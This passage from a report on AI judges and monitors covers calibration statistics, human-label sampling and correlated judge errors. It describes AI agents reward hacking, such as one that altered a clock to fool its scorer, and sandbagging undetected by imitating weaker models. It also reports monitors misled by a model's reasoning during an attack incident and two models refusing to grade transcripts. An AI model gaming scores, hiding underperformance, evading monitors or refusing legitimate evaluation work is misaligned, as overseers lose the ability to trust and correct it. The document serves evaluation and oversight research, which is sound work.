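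The assumption is especially risky when an operator uses one calibration set to compare two models. Suppose both models produce 5% faulty items, but the judge's false positive rate is 10% on the first model's work and 13% on the second's, perhaps because the second's style is less familiar. If the operator corrects the second model's result using the first model's error rates, the second appears to have a fault rate of 9.75%, nearly twice the true one.

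Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where this reversed the result. Two judges graded how the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
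| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared calibration, the correction made the error worse, and the 95% intervals excluded zero, so the wrong answer appeared statistically significant. With separate calibration, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about 100 points wide or more. PPI++ identified the better model but exaggerated its lead. Its interval excluded the true value with Mistral Large as the judge and barely included it with Gemma 4 31B.

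Fiedler proposes two checks. The first is Youden's J, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the divisor in the Rogan–Gladen formula. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The second is the difference in J between the two models being judged, because any mismatch in the judge's error rates causes a bias proportional to 1/J. In the biology test, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so an operator should have known not to share calibration between the two models.

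A small difference in J doesn't make shared calibration safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Shared calibration still produced a lead for Qwen of 5.7 to 8.9 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. Measuring J for each model also requires human labels for each, which offsets some of the labelling that sharing avoids. Fiedler advises evaluators to report the correction method, the calibration design, J and the difference in J between models, and to weaken their conclusions when these look poor.

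### How far a judge can stretch human labels

Better statistics can't make up for a judge whose verdicts carry little information. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a judge no better at its task than the model it grades can at most double the effective number of human labels. With 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts from such a judge, an operator can do no better than with 400 human labels and no judge.

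Dorner and colleagues first prove that the best possible multiplier is 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. They then prove that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with people on at least 50% of items and makes at least as many mistakes as there are faults in the model's work.

If 5% of items are faulty, a judge that catches every fault and raises one false alarm per fault has a ρ² of 0.47 and a multiplier of 1.9, which is close to the limit. At the same fault rate, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 is wrong about 11% of items, more than twice the fault rate. Its multiplier is 1.18, so 200 labels give about as much precision as 236 would without the judge. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 is wrong about only 1.45% of items. This is below the fault rate, so the limit no longer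 applies, and the multiplier is 3.7.

The theorem concerns the evaluation of strong new models, but its condition is also easy to meet in monitoring, where faults are rare. If 1 action in 1,000 is faulty, the limit applies unless the judge is wrong about fewer than 1 action in 1,000. The judge that misses 10% of faults and has a 1% false positive rate is wrong about roughly 10 in 1,000, and its multiplier is 1.08.

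Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on two benchmarks. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they replaced the answer key with a judge model's answers. The multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. For MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two responses, they used GPT-4 to judge six models. The multiplier came close to two in some cases but never reached it.

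The theorem covers yes-or-no verdicts, unbiased estimates and human labels drawn uniformly at random. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped on MMLU, but a similar limit still applies when the judge is weaker than the model. Operators can expect larger savings when checking an item is much easier than producing it. For example, if a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

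### How many human labels to collect

The same correlation tells an operator how many labels to collect. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the number of human reviews that would be enough without a judge, n*. If a judge assesses N items and R² is the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones, the number of human reviews needed for the same precision is

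n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 judged items, 65 human reviews are enough. With 100 reviews, the team needs only about 400 judged items. The number of reviews can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many items the judge assesses. When Dorner and colleagues' limit applies, R² is at most 0.5, so the team needs at least 100 reviews.

Many judges have a lower R² than the one in Kim's example. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9, R² is 0.15 at a fault rate of 5%, so 170 of the 200 reviews would still be necessary. Operators have to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the estimate is too high, they will collect too few labels. They also need to trust the labels, since all these methods assume the human verdict is correct.

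### Why people must check passes as well as flags

Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 assesses 10,000 items, 500 of them faulty. It flags 1,300 items, including 350 faulty ones, and passes 8,700, including 150 faulty ones. A team that checked every flagged item but none of the passed ones would estimate the fault rate at 3.5% instead of 5% and could not calculate the judge's sensitivity.

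The simplest remedy is to check a random sample of all items. A sample of 200 would contain about 26 flags and 174 passes, with only about three missed faults among the passes. In a stratified sample, the operator instead divides the items into groups, called strata, and decides how many to check from each. The natural strata here are flags and passes. The overall fault rate is then

(flag share × fault rate among flags) + (pass share × fault rate among passes)

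Checking 67 flags and 133 passes gives a 95% margin of about 2.4 points, compared with 3.0 points for counting faults in 200 random items. If a team already checks every flag in its review queue, it can use all 200 extra checks on passes and reduce the margin to about 1.6 points.

The weights in the formula are essential. An operator who checked 100 flags and 100 passes would find about 29 faults and, without the weights, might wrongly conclude that 14% of the traffic is faulty.

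The benefit of stratifying varies widely. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested stratifying on language models that rate how relevant documents are to a search. They simulated human checking until the average size of the models' errors was known to within 0.05 of a grade. Dividing the items by the model's own rating reduced the necessary checks by 12% to 76%. Also dividing them by the model's confidence in its rating increased the largest reduction to 86%, with 115 checks needed instead of 824.

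But stratifying can also increase the number of checks needed. This happened when Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's kappa on a collection where over 85% of the ratings fell into one stratum. In one case, they needed 3,025 checks, compared with 1,298 for simple random sampling. The same could happen with a judge that passes nearly everything.

Kim finds smaller savings from grouping items by how well the judge predicts human ratings. With an R² of 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, putting more human reviews into the second group saved up to 12.9%. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saved barely 2%. Allocating the reviews badly has a larger effect. In one of Kim's examples, the best allocation needs 94 human reviews, while one that favors the group where the judge is reliable needs 195 for the same precision.

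### What a clean sample of passes can prove

If people check a sample of passes and find no faults, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3 divided by the number of items checked. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

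The rule comes from the probability of finding no faults in n random checks, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if a share p of passes is faulty. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

If people check 300 random passes and find no faults, up to about 1% of passes could still be faulty, which would mean 10,000 missed faults in a million passes. If people had also confirmed 1,000 faults among the cases the judge flagged, the judge's false negative rate could be anywhere from zero to about 91%. To show that the million passes contain fewer than 100 faults, people would have to check about 30,000 of them at random and find none faulty.

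Lawyers face the same problem in electronic discovery, where a party to a lawsuit must search its files and hand over the relevant ones, called "responsive" documents. The usual check is an elusion test, which the law firm Sidley describes as a review of a random sample from the "null set", the documents that no search term matched or that reviewers judged not responsive. Courts have ordered such tests even for plain keyword searches. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* reports one such order in a case involving the City of Rockford.

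In a patent dispute between O2COOL and Deal Genius (FindLaw), a sample of 2,397 documents from the null set, which the search had discarded, contained two responsive ones, or 0.08%. At that rate, the search would have missed about 420 responsive documents in a discard pile of 500,000, with a 95% upper limit of about 1,300.

Elusion tests are popular partly because they are simpler than measuring recall directly. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, notes that when responsive documents are rare, a random sample has to be very large to contain enough of them for a useful estimate of recall.

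But a low elusion rate can hide poor recall. In the 10,000-item example, only 1.7% of the judge's passes are faulty, but these make up 30% of all faults. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already marked as responsive or not responsive. For an AI judge, the equivalent is to check random samples of both passes and flags, including flags that a reviewer has already confirmed or dismissed.

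## Tests of judges against human labels

The corrections in the previous section require a judge's error rates. To measure them, people label a fixed set of items, the judge grades the same items without seeing the labels, and the tester counts both kinds of error.

Human labelers should not see the judge's verdicts, because people are more likely to approve a verdict than to reach the same one independently. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark built on business cases, reports both kinds of comparison. Experts rated 96% of the judge's grading acceptable or mainly acceptable, but when they scored answers themselves, 40% of their scores were within ten percentage points of the judge's. "Acceptable" is a looser standard than ten points, which explains part of the difference, but the 96% figure alone would make the judge seem far closer to the experts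 than it was.

### METR's test on agent transcripts

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was using AI judges to look for cheating in its evaluations but had no labelled data to test them on. In October 2025 it released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a set of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. The agents ran on 21 models.

MALT mainly covers two behaviours, reward hacking and sandbagging. An agent reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring, or ignores the task's rules, instead of doing the work as intended. For example, one agent had to make a training script run faster while still training the model, but it linked to the untrained original model and presented that as the result. An agent sandbags when it deliberately performs worse than it could, for example by planting mistakes or refusing on a pretext.

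| Transcripts | Number | How METR obtained them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reward hacking | 103 | Searched existing runs for odd scores and suspicious keywords, with some help from AI models, then reviewed each case by hand |
| Other natural behaviour, such as giving up early or hard-coding answers | 81 | Found in existing runs |
| Prompted behaviour, mostly resembling sandbagging | 1,505 | Instructed a model to misbehave |
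| Benign, reviewed | 1,014 | Checked by hand |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | Not checked by hand; about 6% probably have the wrong label |

Some runs have several labels, so the numbers add up to slightly more than the total. METR tested its judges only on the 2,690 transcripts that people had reviewed.

The sandbagging cases are largely artificial. METR looked for natural ones but found little beyond agents that gave up early, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag without getting caught. The model often mentioned this instruction in its written reasoning. METR had another model edit those remarks out because they would have given the answer away.

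Each judge read a transcript in chunks and scored it from 0 to 10 for reward hacking or sandbagging. The best judge ranked a random reward-hacking run above a random benign one 96% of the time, and the best result for sandbagging was 91%. METR set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 5%, about as many false alarms as its researchers could check during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging, which METR rounds to 80–90% in its summary.

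The reward-hacking figure is imprecise because there were few cases. Even if the test included all 103, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 79% to 92%. The main test was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because it compared runs showing the target behaviour with entirely benign runs and left out runs with other kinds of misbehaviour.

### Why MALT does not establish real-world detection

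METR considers a good score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. The natural cases are few and lack variety, and none involves severe sandbagging. The prompted cases are often obvious, and METR made little effort to get the agents to hide their behaviour well. A model that hid its behaviour better would probably escape detection more often, so the 78% may be too high.

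Some sandbagging may also leave no trace in a transcript, because an agent that skilfully imitates a weaker model produces the same record as a weaker model would. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the judges, the judges became worse at detecting sandbagging but stayed about equally good at detecting reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code. The reward-hacking result is weaker evidence, however, because few of those runs had visible reasoning to hide.

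*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate concealment more directly. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team could not reliably identify which ones did. Methods that relied only on the models' behaviour failed when a model imitated a weaker one well.

MALT also contains only the faults that METR found. Cheating that produced no odd score or suspicious keyword, and that the AI-assisted search missed, is probably absent from the natural cases, so the test can't show how often judges miss it. Judges can overlook even blatant cheating. One agent changed the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real running time. The model o4-mini gave this run a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. During its evaluation of GPT-5,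 METR also found a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its judges had not flagged.

### Newer models on the same transcripts

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two models from the original study. They did this partly in response to METR's heavy use of AI analysts in an incident investigation. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so the results would be comparable.

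| Caught at a false positive rate of 5% | METR, October 2025 | Hall and Thompson, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 87% | Nearly all |
| Sandbagging | 78% | About 80% |

The new models caught most of the reward hacking that earlier models had missed, but hardly any of the missed sandbagging. Some sandbagging transcripts may not contain the evidence a judge needs, though errors in the labels or an unsuitable prompt could also explain the result. The gain on reward hacking may be partly an artefact, because METR had published 7,179 of the transcripts a year earlier and the newer models may have seen them in training.

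Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to grade the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked. An operator still has to decide how to handle items the judge refuses to grade, because counting a refusal as a pass adds to the false negatives.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI judges are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that using them to catch nearly every case is not feasible, because catching more cases means sorting through more false alarms.

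Their conclusion about prevalence holds only if the operator corrects for the judge's errors and misbehaviour is not too rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that an agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. If that is the true rate, a judge with METR's error rates for reward hacking would flag 6.6% of sessions, more than three times the true share.

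Because faults are rare here, the correction depends heavily on an accurate false positive rate. A test on 1,014 benign runs, the same number of runs as people reviewed for MALT, measures a false positive rate of 5% to within about 1.3 percentage points. That uncertainty alone would leave the corrected estimate between 0.4% and 3.6%.

### Graders of expert work

Experts often disagree about the quality of professional work, so testers compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. *GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from a wide range of occupations, made this comparison for an automated grader that chooses the better of two pieces of work. The grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts and about 50% expected from random guessing.

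The gap of five points understates how much worse the grader may be. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, every expert finds it with probability q, and all errors are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If two equally accurate experts agree on 71% of comparisons, each is right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such an expert 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. The grader therefore makes about 25 errors per 100 comparisons, and an expert makes about 18. These figures are rough because they assume that each comparison has a single right answer and that people and models make mistakes independently, which may not be true.

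The human labels were also unstable. When other experts reviewed tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. Some of the grader's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels. Replacing the experts is still attractive because an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work.

Reported agreement is much higher for newer graders on a different kind of task. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work with visual documents, used GPT-6 Luna as the grader. On 50 tasks, Luna's verdicts matched those of human experts 96.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91.

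The 66% and 96% figures come from different grading tasks, so they do not show that graders improved that much in a year. In GDPval, the grader had to decide which of two pieces of work was better overall. In MKA, it checks a piece of work against a list of criteria, on average about 71 per task, that state the expected value or property. An expert had spent three to eight hours on each task assembling the files, solving it and writing these criteria. Much of the expert judgment was therefore already in the answer key, which an operator monitoring live traffic usually doesn't have.

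MKA's human baseline was also much higher, with experts agreeing with one another 99.8% of the time. Two experts disagreed on about 1 verdict in 500, while the grader and an expert disagreed on about 1 in 26, or 19 times as often. The GDPval grader disagreed with experts only about 1.2 times as often as they disagreed with each other, so by this comparison it was closer to human performance despite its lower score.

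Even when experts disagree a great deal, a judge may follow their average. *SteuerLLM* (2026), which tested language models on German tax law, had three specialists grade 20 statements, and all three gave the same grade to only 3. Yet across 59 statements, the automated grader's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the average human score, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Averaging cancels out some of the individual differences, so a judge can match the average better than any one expert does.

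A correlation between a judge's scores and human scores does not show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. If a judge added ten points to every score, its ranking would stay the same, but many faulty answers would rise above the pass mark. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, the automated scores were on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than the human ones. Before an operator turns such scores into flags, it has to measure the rates of false alarms and missed faults at the chosen threshold.

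### Errors concentrated in one group

An overall error rate can hide a judge's poor performance on a particular group of items. Suppose 90% of a company's acceptable conversations are in English, and its judge wrongly flags 2% of those and 32% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is 5%, which looks tolerable, but conversations in other languages are wrongly flagged 16 times as often as those in English.

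*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) gives a precise definition of such errors for judges that choose between two answers. Let f be the judge's stated probability that people prefer the first answer, and let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The bias for a group of comparisons is

largest value, over all confidence bands, of |average of (Y − f)|

A confidence band is a range of f, such as 70% to 90%, and the average covers only the group's comparisons in that band. For example, the group might be comparisons where the first answer is much longer than the second. If the judge's probability averages 80% in this band but people prefer the longer answer only 60% of the time, the bias is at least 20 percentage points.

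Without the division into groups, opposite errors can cancel out. If a judge overrates long answers by 20 points and underrates short ones by 20 points when they come first, its average error may be zero. The confidence bands prevent similar cancellation within a group, where a judge may be overconfident at the top of its scale and underconfident at the bottom.

The paper's method, CallM, uses labelled comparisons to adjust the judge's probabilities for many groups at once. It can correct some errors in groups that nobody has named, if the numerical representation of the text reflects the pattern of errors. If the representation captures neither the group nor the errors, some bias can remain. Adding group membership as an input removes that part of the bias. On five benchmarks, CallM reduced errors within groups and improved the judge's predictions.

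To check a particular group, an operator needs enough labels from it. A random sample of 1,000 acceptable conversations would include only about 100 that are not in English, so the 32% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Labelling more items from the group solves this, but the operator must first suspect a problem there.

### Whether a second AI judge is an independent check

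Adding a second judge from another company helps most if the two make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

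Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing both judges with better ones may therefore reduce their errors while making the remaining errors more alike.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority of 100 human labels served as the right answer. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about

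k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2. However many similar judges an operator added, the number could never exceed 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. They gave a unanimous verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, almost none of the unanimous verdicts would have been wrong. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. An operator who doesn't know in advance which judge is best may still prefer a panel.

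The task may explain some of this, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so a "wrong" verdict is sometimes just a minority view. But the same measure gave 5.8 independent votes for human annotators on the main dataset, so the models' errors overlapped much more than people's did. The panel was worth a similar number of votes, 2.0, on a task of choosing the better of two responses.

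A second judge can still be useful. The table covers two hypothetical judges that each miss 20% of faults and flag 5% of acceptable items. The last column applies Kohli's correlation of 0.39 to both kinds of error, but only as an illustration, because the correlation will differ from task to task.

| | One judge | Two judges, independent errors | Two judges, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults missed if either judge can flag an item | 20% | 4% | 10% |
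| Acceptable items flagged if either can | 5% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Faults missed if both must flag an item | 20% | 36% | 30% |
| Acceptable items flagged if both must | 5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

When either judge can flag an item, adding the second judge halves the misses, but if their errors were independent, only a fifth of the misses would remain. When both judges must agree to flag an item, false alarms are about eight times as common as they would be with independent errors. An operator therefore has to test the pair together on labelled items and can't just multiply the two error rates.

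Automated judges of different types can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of judge, called a decision model. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The errors stayed correlated when the testers switched to each vendor's more advanced models. Passing items from one type of judge to the other brought only small gains.

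The reason is unclear from the study. The judges may all have applied the criteria too literally or lacked the raters' unwritten conventions, and the raters disagreed with each other on some items. Agreement between two AI judges cannot replace human labels, because both can misread a criterion in the same way and agree perfectly on wrong answers.

### When the judge shares an error with the model it judges

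A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a separate calibration for each pair of judge and model.

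Choosing a judge from another company reduces the risk of favouritism without removing it. Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI model as their grader partly to avoid favouring Google's Gemini. They saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI either, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last among the models they evaluated. That is weak evidence, because a model can come last even with an inflated score. A stronger test would use human labels to measure the grader's errors on each company's models, then compare them.

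A judge can also pick up an error from the reasoning of the model it is judging. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its monitors on records of incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that the internet around it was simulated. A monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it was shown this reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed it the actions and their results.

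In another incident, an internal research model eventually noticed the harm it was causing and said so in its reasoning. The monitor flagged this incident when it could read the reasoning, but not when it saw only the actions and results. In a third incident, the monitor flagged about half of the attacking model's actions. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and accepting a flag from either, would therefore have caught all three incidents. It would also raise more false alarms, but three incidents are too few to estimate how many.

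## Judges that report to human reviewers

MagicSchool's AI judges review past output from its school tools and send whatever they flag to a small team of analysts. Each judge looks for one kind of fault, such as excessive praise, a false claim or a reply that breaks off mid-sentence, and explains its verdict in writing. The flags help the company decide whether to change a product. They don't block any output, and a separate system moderates live chats.

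The judges' 2.5 million evaluations in six months produced 140,000 flags, about 770 a day. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second language model re-examine every flag, and in 94% of cases it did not confirm the fault.

The second model rejected 94% of the flags, but it can be wrong too, so the true share of false alarms may differ. If it confirms a share s of the real faults it checks, at most 6%/s of the flags were right, which is 12% if it misses half of the real faults. The exercise gives no information about faults the judges missed, because the second model was not given the items they had passed.

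### Three ways to cut the false alarms

The team had 21 judges to fix and combined three remedies differently for each.

The simplest measure was to require that repeated runs all flag a response before it reaches the main queue. Sixteen of the judges now do this, with up to three, four or five runs of the same model and criteria. The runs happen in sequence and stop at the first pass, so an acceptable response usually needs only one call. If any run flags a response before a later run passes it, the system records the response as a "minority report", which analysts can read at lower priority.

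The team also chose a model for each kind of fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked best for many judgments of tone, writing and teaching. GPT-5.4 did better when finding the fault was much like working through a checklist, as with mathematical errors and broken formatting. The best model often depended on the number of runs, so the team chose the model and the number of runs together.

The remaining remedy was to soften the criteria. Based on their logs, Rohlfs and colleagues credit this with most of the improvement, though they did not formally measure how much each remedy contributed. They used three standard edits: ten judges now pass a response if the violation is a matter of opinion, six flag a fault only if it dominates the response, and eleven must consider the response as a whole, whereas before any one checklist item could trigger a flag.

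The judge of excessive praise shows the effect of all three edits. Under its old criteria, it flagged a response if a short stretch of text contained three or more phrases of inflated praise, so it flagged warm feedback that also corrected the student's work. The new criteria require at least five such phrases. The praise must also be obvious on a careful first reading, be the main substance of the response, and visibly crowd out the teaching.

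These methods failed for five other judges, most of which check whether a response followed the instructions in a conversation. Their best versions still flagged between 2% and 21% of test cases. A fixed set of criteria can't cover such long and varied instructions, so the company now prefers to build a separate judge for each of the most important instructions.

### What repeated runs do to both kinds of error

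Suppose a single run flags a particular item with probability p. If runs on that item are independent, all k runs flag it with probability pᵏ.

| Chance that one run flags the item | Chance that three runs all do | Chance that five runs all do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.00003% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% |

If the item in the top row is acceptable, the panel nearly eliminates the false alarm. If the item in the 90% row is faulty, a single run misses it one time in ten, but a panel of five misses it four times in ten. Requiring unanimity can only increase the false negative rate, because the first run alone would have flagged every response that the panel flags.

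Minority reports recover some of these misses. If each run has a 70% chance of catching a fault, the fault has a 17% chance of reaching the main queue through a panel of five and a 53% chance of becoming a minority report. In the other 30% of cases, the first run misses the fault and the process ends, leaving nothing for an analyst to follow up.

The benefit is also smaller than the table suggests, because p varies from item to item. Some false alarms are random and a second run corrects them, but others come from a misreading of the criteria that the model repeats every time. In an early trial with three of MagicSchool's judges, going from one run to three reduced flags by only about 40%. One of them, the student-safety judge, originally flagged 1.4% of the test cases. If it had the same chance of flagging every case, all three runs would have flagged only about 3 cases in a million.

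The 40% figure also limits how many flags five runs can remove. A single run flags an item with probability p, and three runs all flag it with probability p³, so the average of p² over the single-run flags is 0.6. Five runs keep a share equal to the average of p⁴, which must lie between 0.6², or 0.36, and 0.6. They would therefore leave between 36% and 60% of the original flags. MagicSchool's changes together left about 2%, so if the other judges behaved like these three, better criteria and models reduced flags by a larger factor than the repeated runs did.

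*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across repeated runs of the same judge when it chooses the better of two responses. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for judges from the Qwen3 family and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula that Kohli used for panels, five runs of a Qwen3 judge count as barely more than one independent vote, and five runs of a MiniMax judge count as about 1.3. The five different models in Kohli's panel counted as about two. MagicSchool considered using a mix of models in this way but decided that the gain did not justify the extra complexity.

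Some judges vary much more between runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench gave the same verdict across three runs in only 61% of cases. Repeating the check with such a judge would remove more false alarms, but it would also miss more real faults.

A consistent judge is not necessarily accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges whose self-agreement exceeded 0.95 despite severe position bias. A judge that always chose the first of two answers would be perfectly consistent. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that one or two runs were enough to make a judge's essay grades reproducible, but on most of the tests, averaging more runs did not make them as accurate as a second trained human grader's.

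### From 4,002 flags to 88

Rohlfs and colleagues measured the combined effect on a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic requests to MagicSchool's tools, most of them designed to be difficult but not to produce a clear failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each request, and all 21 judges assessed every answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed faults | 24 | 43 |
| False alarms | 3,978 | 45 |
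| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |

If flags on real traffic fell by the same factor, the analysts would receive about 17 a day instead of 770. At five minutes each, checking them would take less than an hour and a half, down from 64 hours.

The two audits behind the table used different methods. People checked all 88 of the later flags. For the 4,002 earlier flags, the team first applied fixed rules, and people assessed the rest. One rule, for example, overruled a flag if the judge's stated reason contradicted its verdict. The rules may have dismissed some real faults, but this can't explain the gain in precision. Even if the rules had wrongly dismissed 100 flags, the precision of the earlier flags would have been only 3%.

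The rise in confirmed faults from 24 to 43 is less certain. It may be real, because the team also added stricter wording on priority faults to nine of the judges. But some of the 19 additional faults may be ones that the old judges flagged and the fixed rules discarded.

Rohlfs and colleagues also contradict themselves about the judge that checks whether a response is complete. They describe its 20 remaining flags as false alarms in the main text but count them as confirmed faults in the caption of a results table. The main text is almost certainly right. Two other judges, which look for malformed and truncated responses, account for 16 and 14 confirmed faults. Adding 20 more would give 50, but the audit confirmed only 43.

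These 20 false alarms are nearly half of the 45 that remain. Without the completeness judge, precision would be 63%. The 20 false alarms are also good evidence against relying on repeated runs, because that judge runs five times and all five runs wrongly flagged each of the 20 answers.

The judges' precision on real traffic is uncertain. The team repeatedly adjusted them against this benchmark and kept no separate cases for a final test, so part of the improvement may be specific to the benchmark. The sample is also small, with 43 confirmed faults in 88 flags, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of about 39% to 59%. Real faults are probably rarer in production, which would lower precision, but ordinary requests may also cause fewer false alarms than deliberately difficult ones.

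The benchmark gives no false negative rate, because nobody checked the answers that the judges passed. The judges probably miss some faults, because 12 of the 21 run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that wrote the answers, and a judge tends to accept errors it would have made itself. Human reviewers could estimate how many faults the judges miss by checking a random sample of passes, with extra checks on the minority reports.

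### What "100% capture" means

To check that the more lenient judges still caught serious failures, the team built a second set of 570 severe cases. In one, a student discloses thoughts of self-harm in the middle of an essay and the AI responds only to the essay. After the changes, every judge flagged all the cases written for it.

The sets for individual judges are small, with 12 to 79 cases each. A judge that caught 73.5% of severe faults would still have a 2.5% chance of catching 12 out of 12, so the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 73.5% for the smallest sets. For the largest set, it is 95.4%.

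Even these intervals are too favourable, because the team used the severe cases to choose the final versions. It required the judges of the most critical faults to catch every one, and rejected other candidates whose results fell sharply. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a judge, each with a true capture rate of 80% for severe faults. If their test results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one version scores 12 out of 12, and the team would then deploy it with an apparent capture rate of 100%.

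The result is even less surprising given how the team selected the cases. They kept a case only if several language models and a human reviewer all agreed that the response was a clear failure. This removed many of the cases that an AI judge would be likely to miss. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say that the figure is not an estimate of recall on real failures.

The set was still useful as a safeguard. Before the changes, the judge of mathematical errors caught only 73% of its severe cases. Testing on the set also showed that a proposed revision of the student-safety criteria would have passed a response that ignored a student's distress, and the team rejected it. Such a test can show that a new version has become dangerously lenient, but passing it doesn't show that the version catches most faults.

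### When the model behind a judge changes

A vendor's upgrade cut the pass rate of MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge from 97% to 11% in a day. No one could have told from the pass rate alone whether the judge had changed or the product had suddenly got worse. Several studies have isolated the effect of changing the judge by keeping the items fixed.

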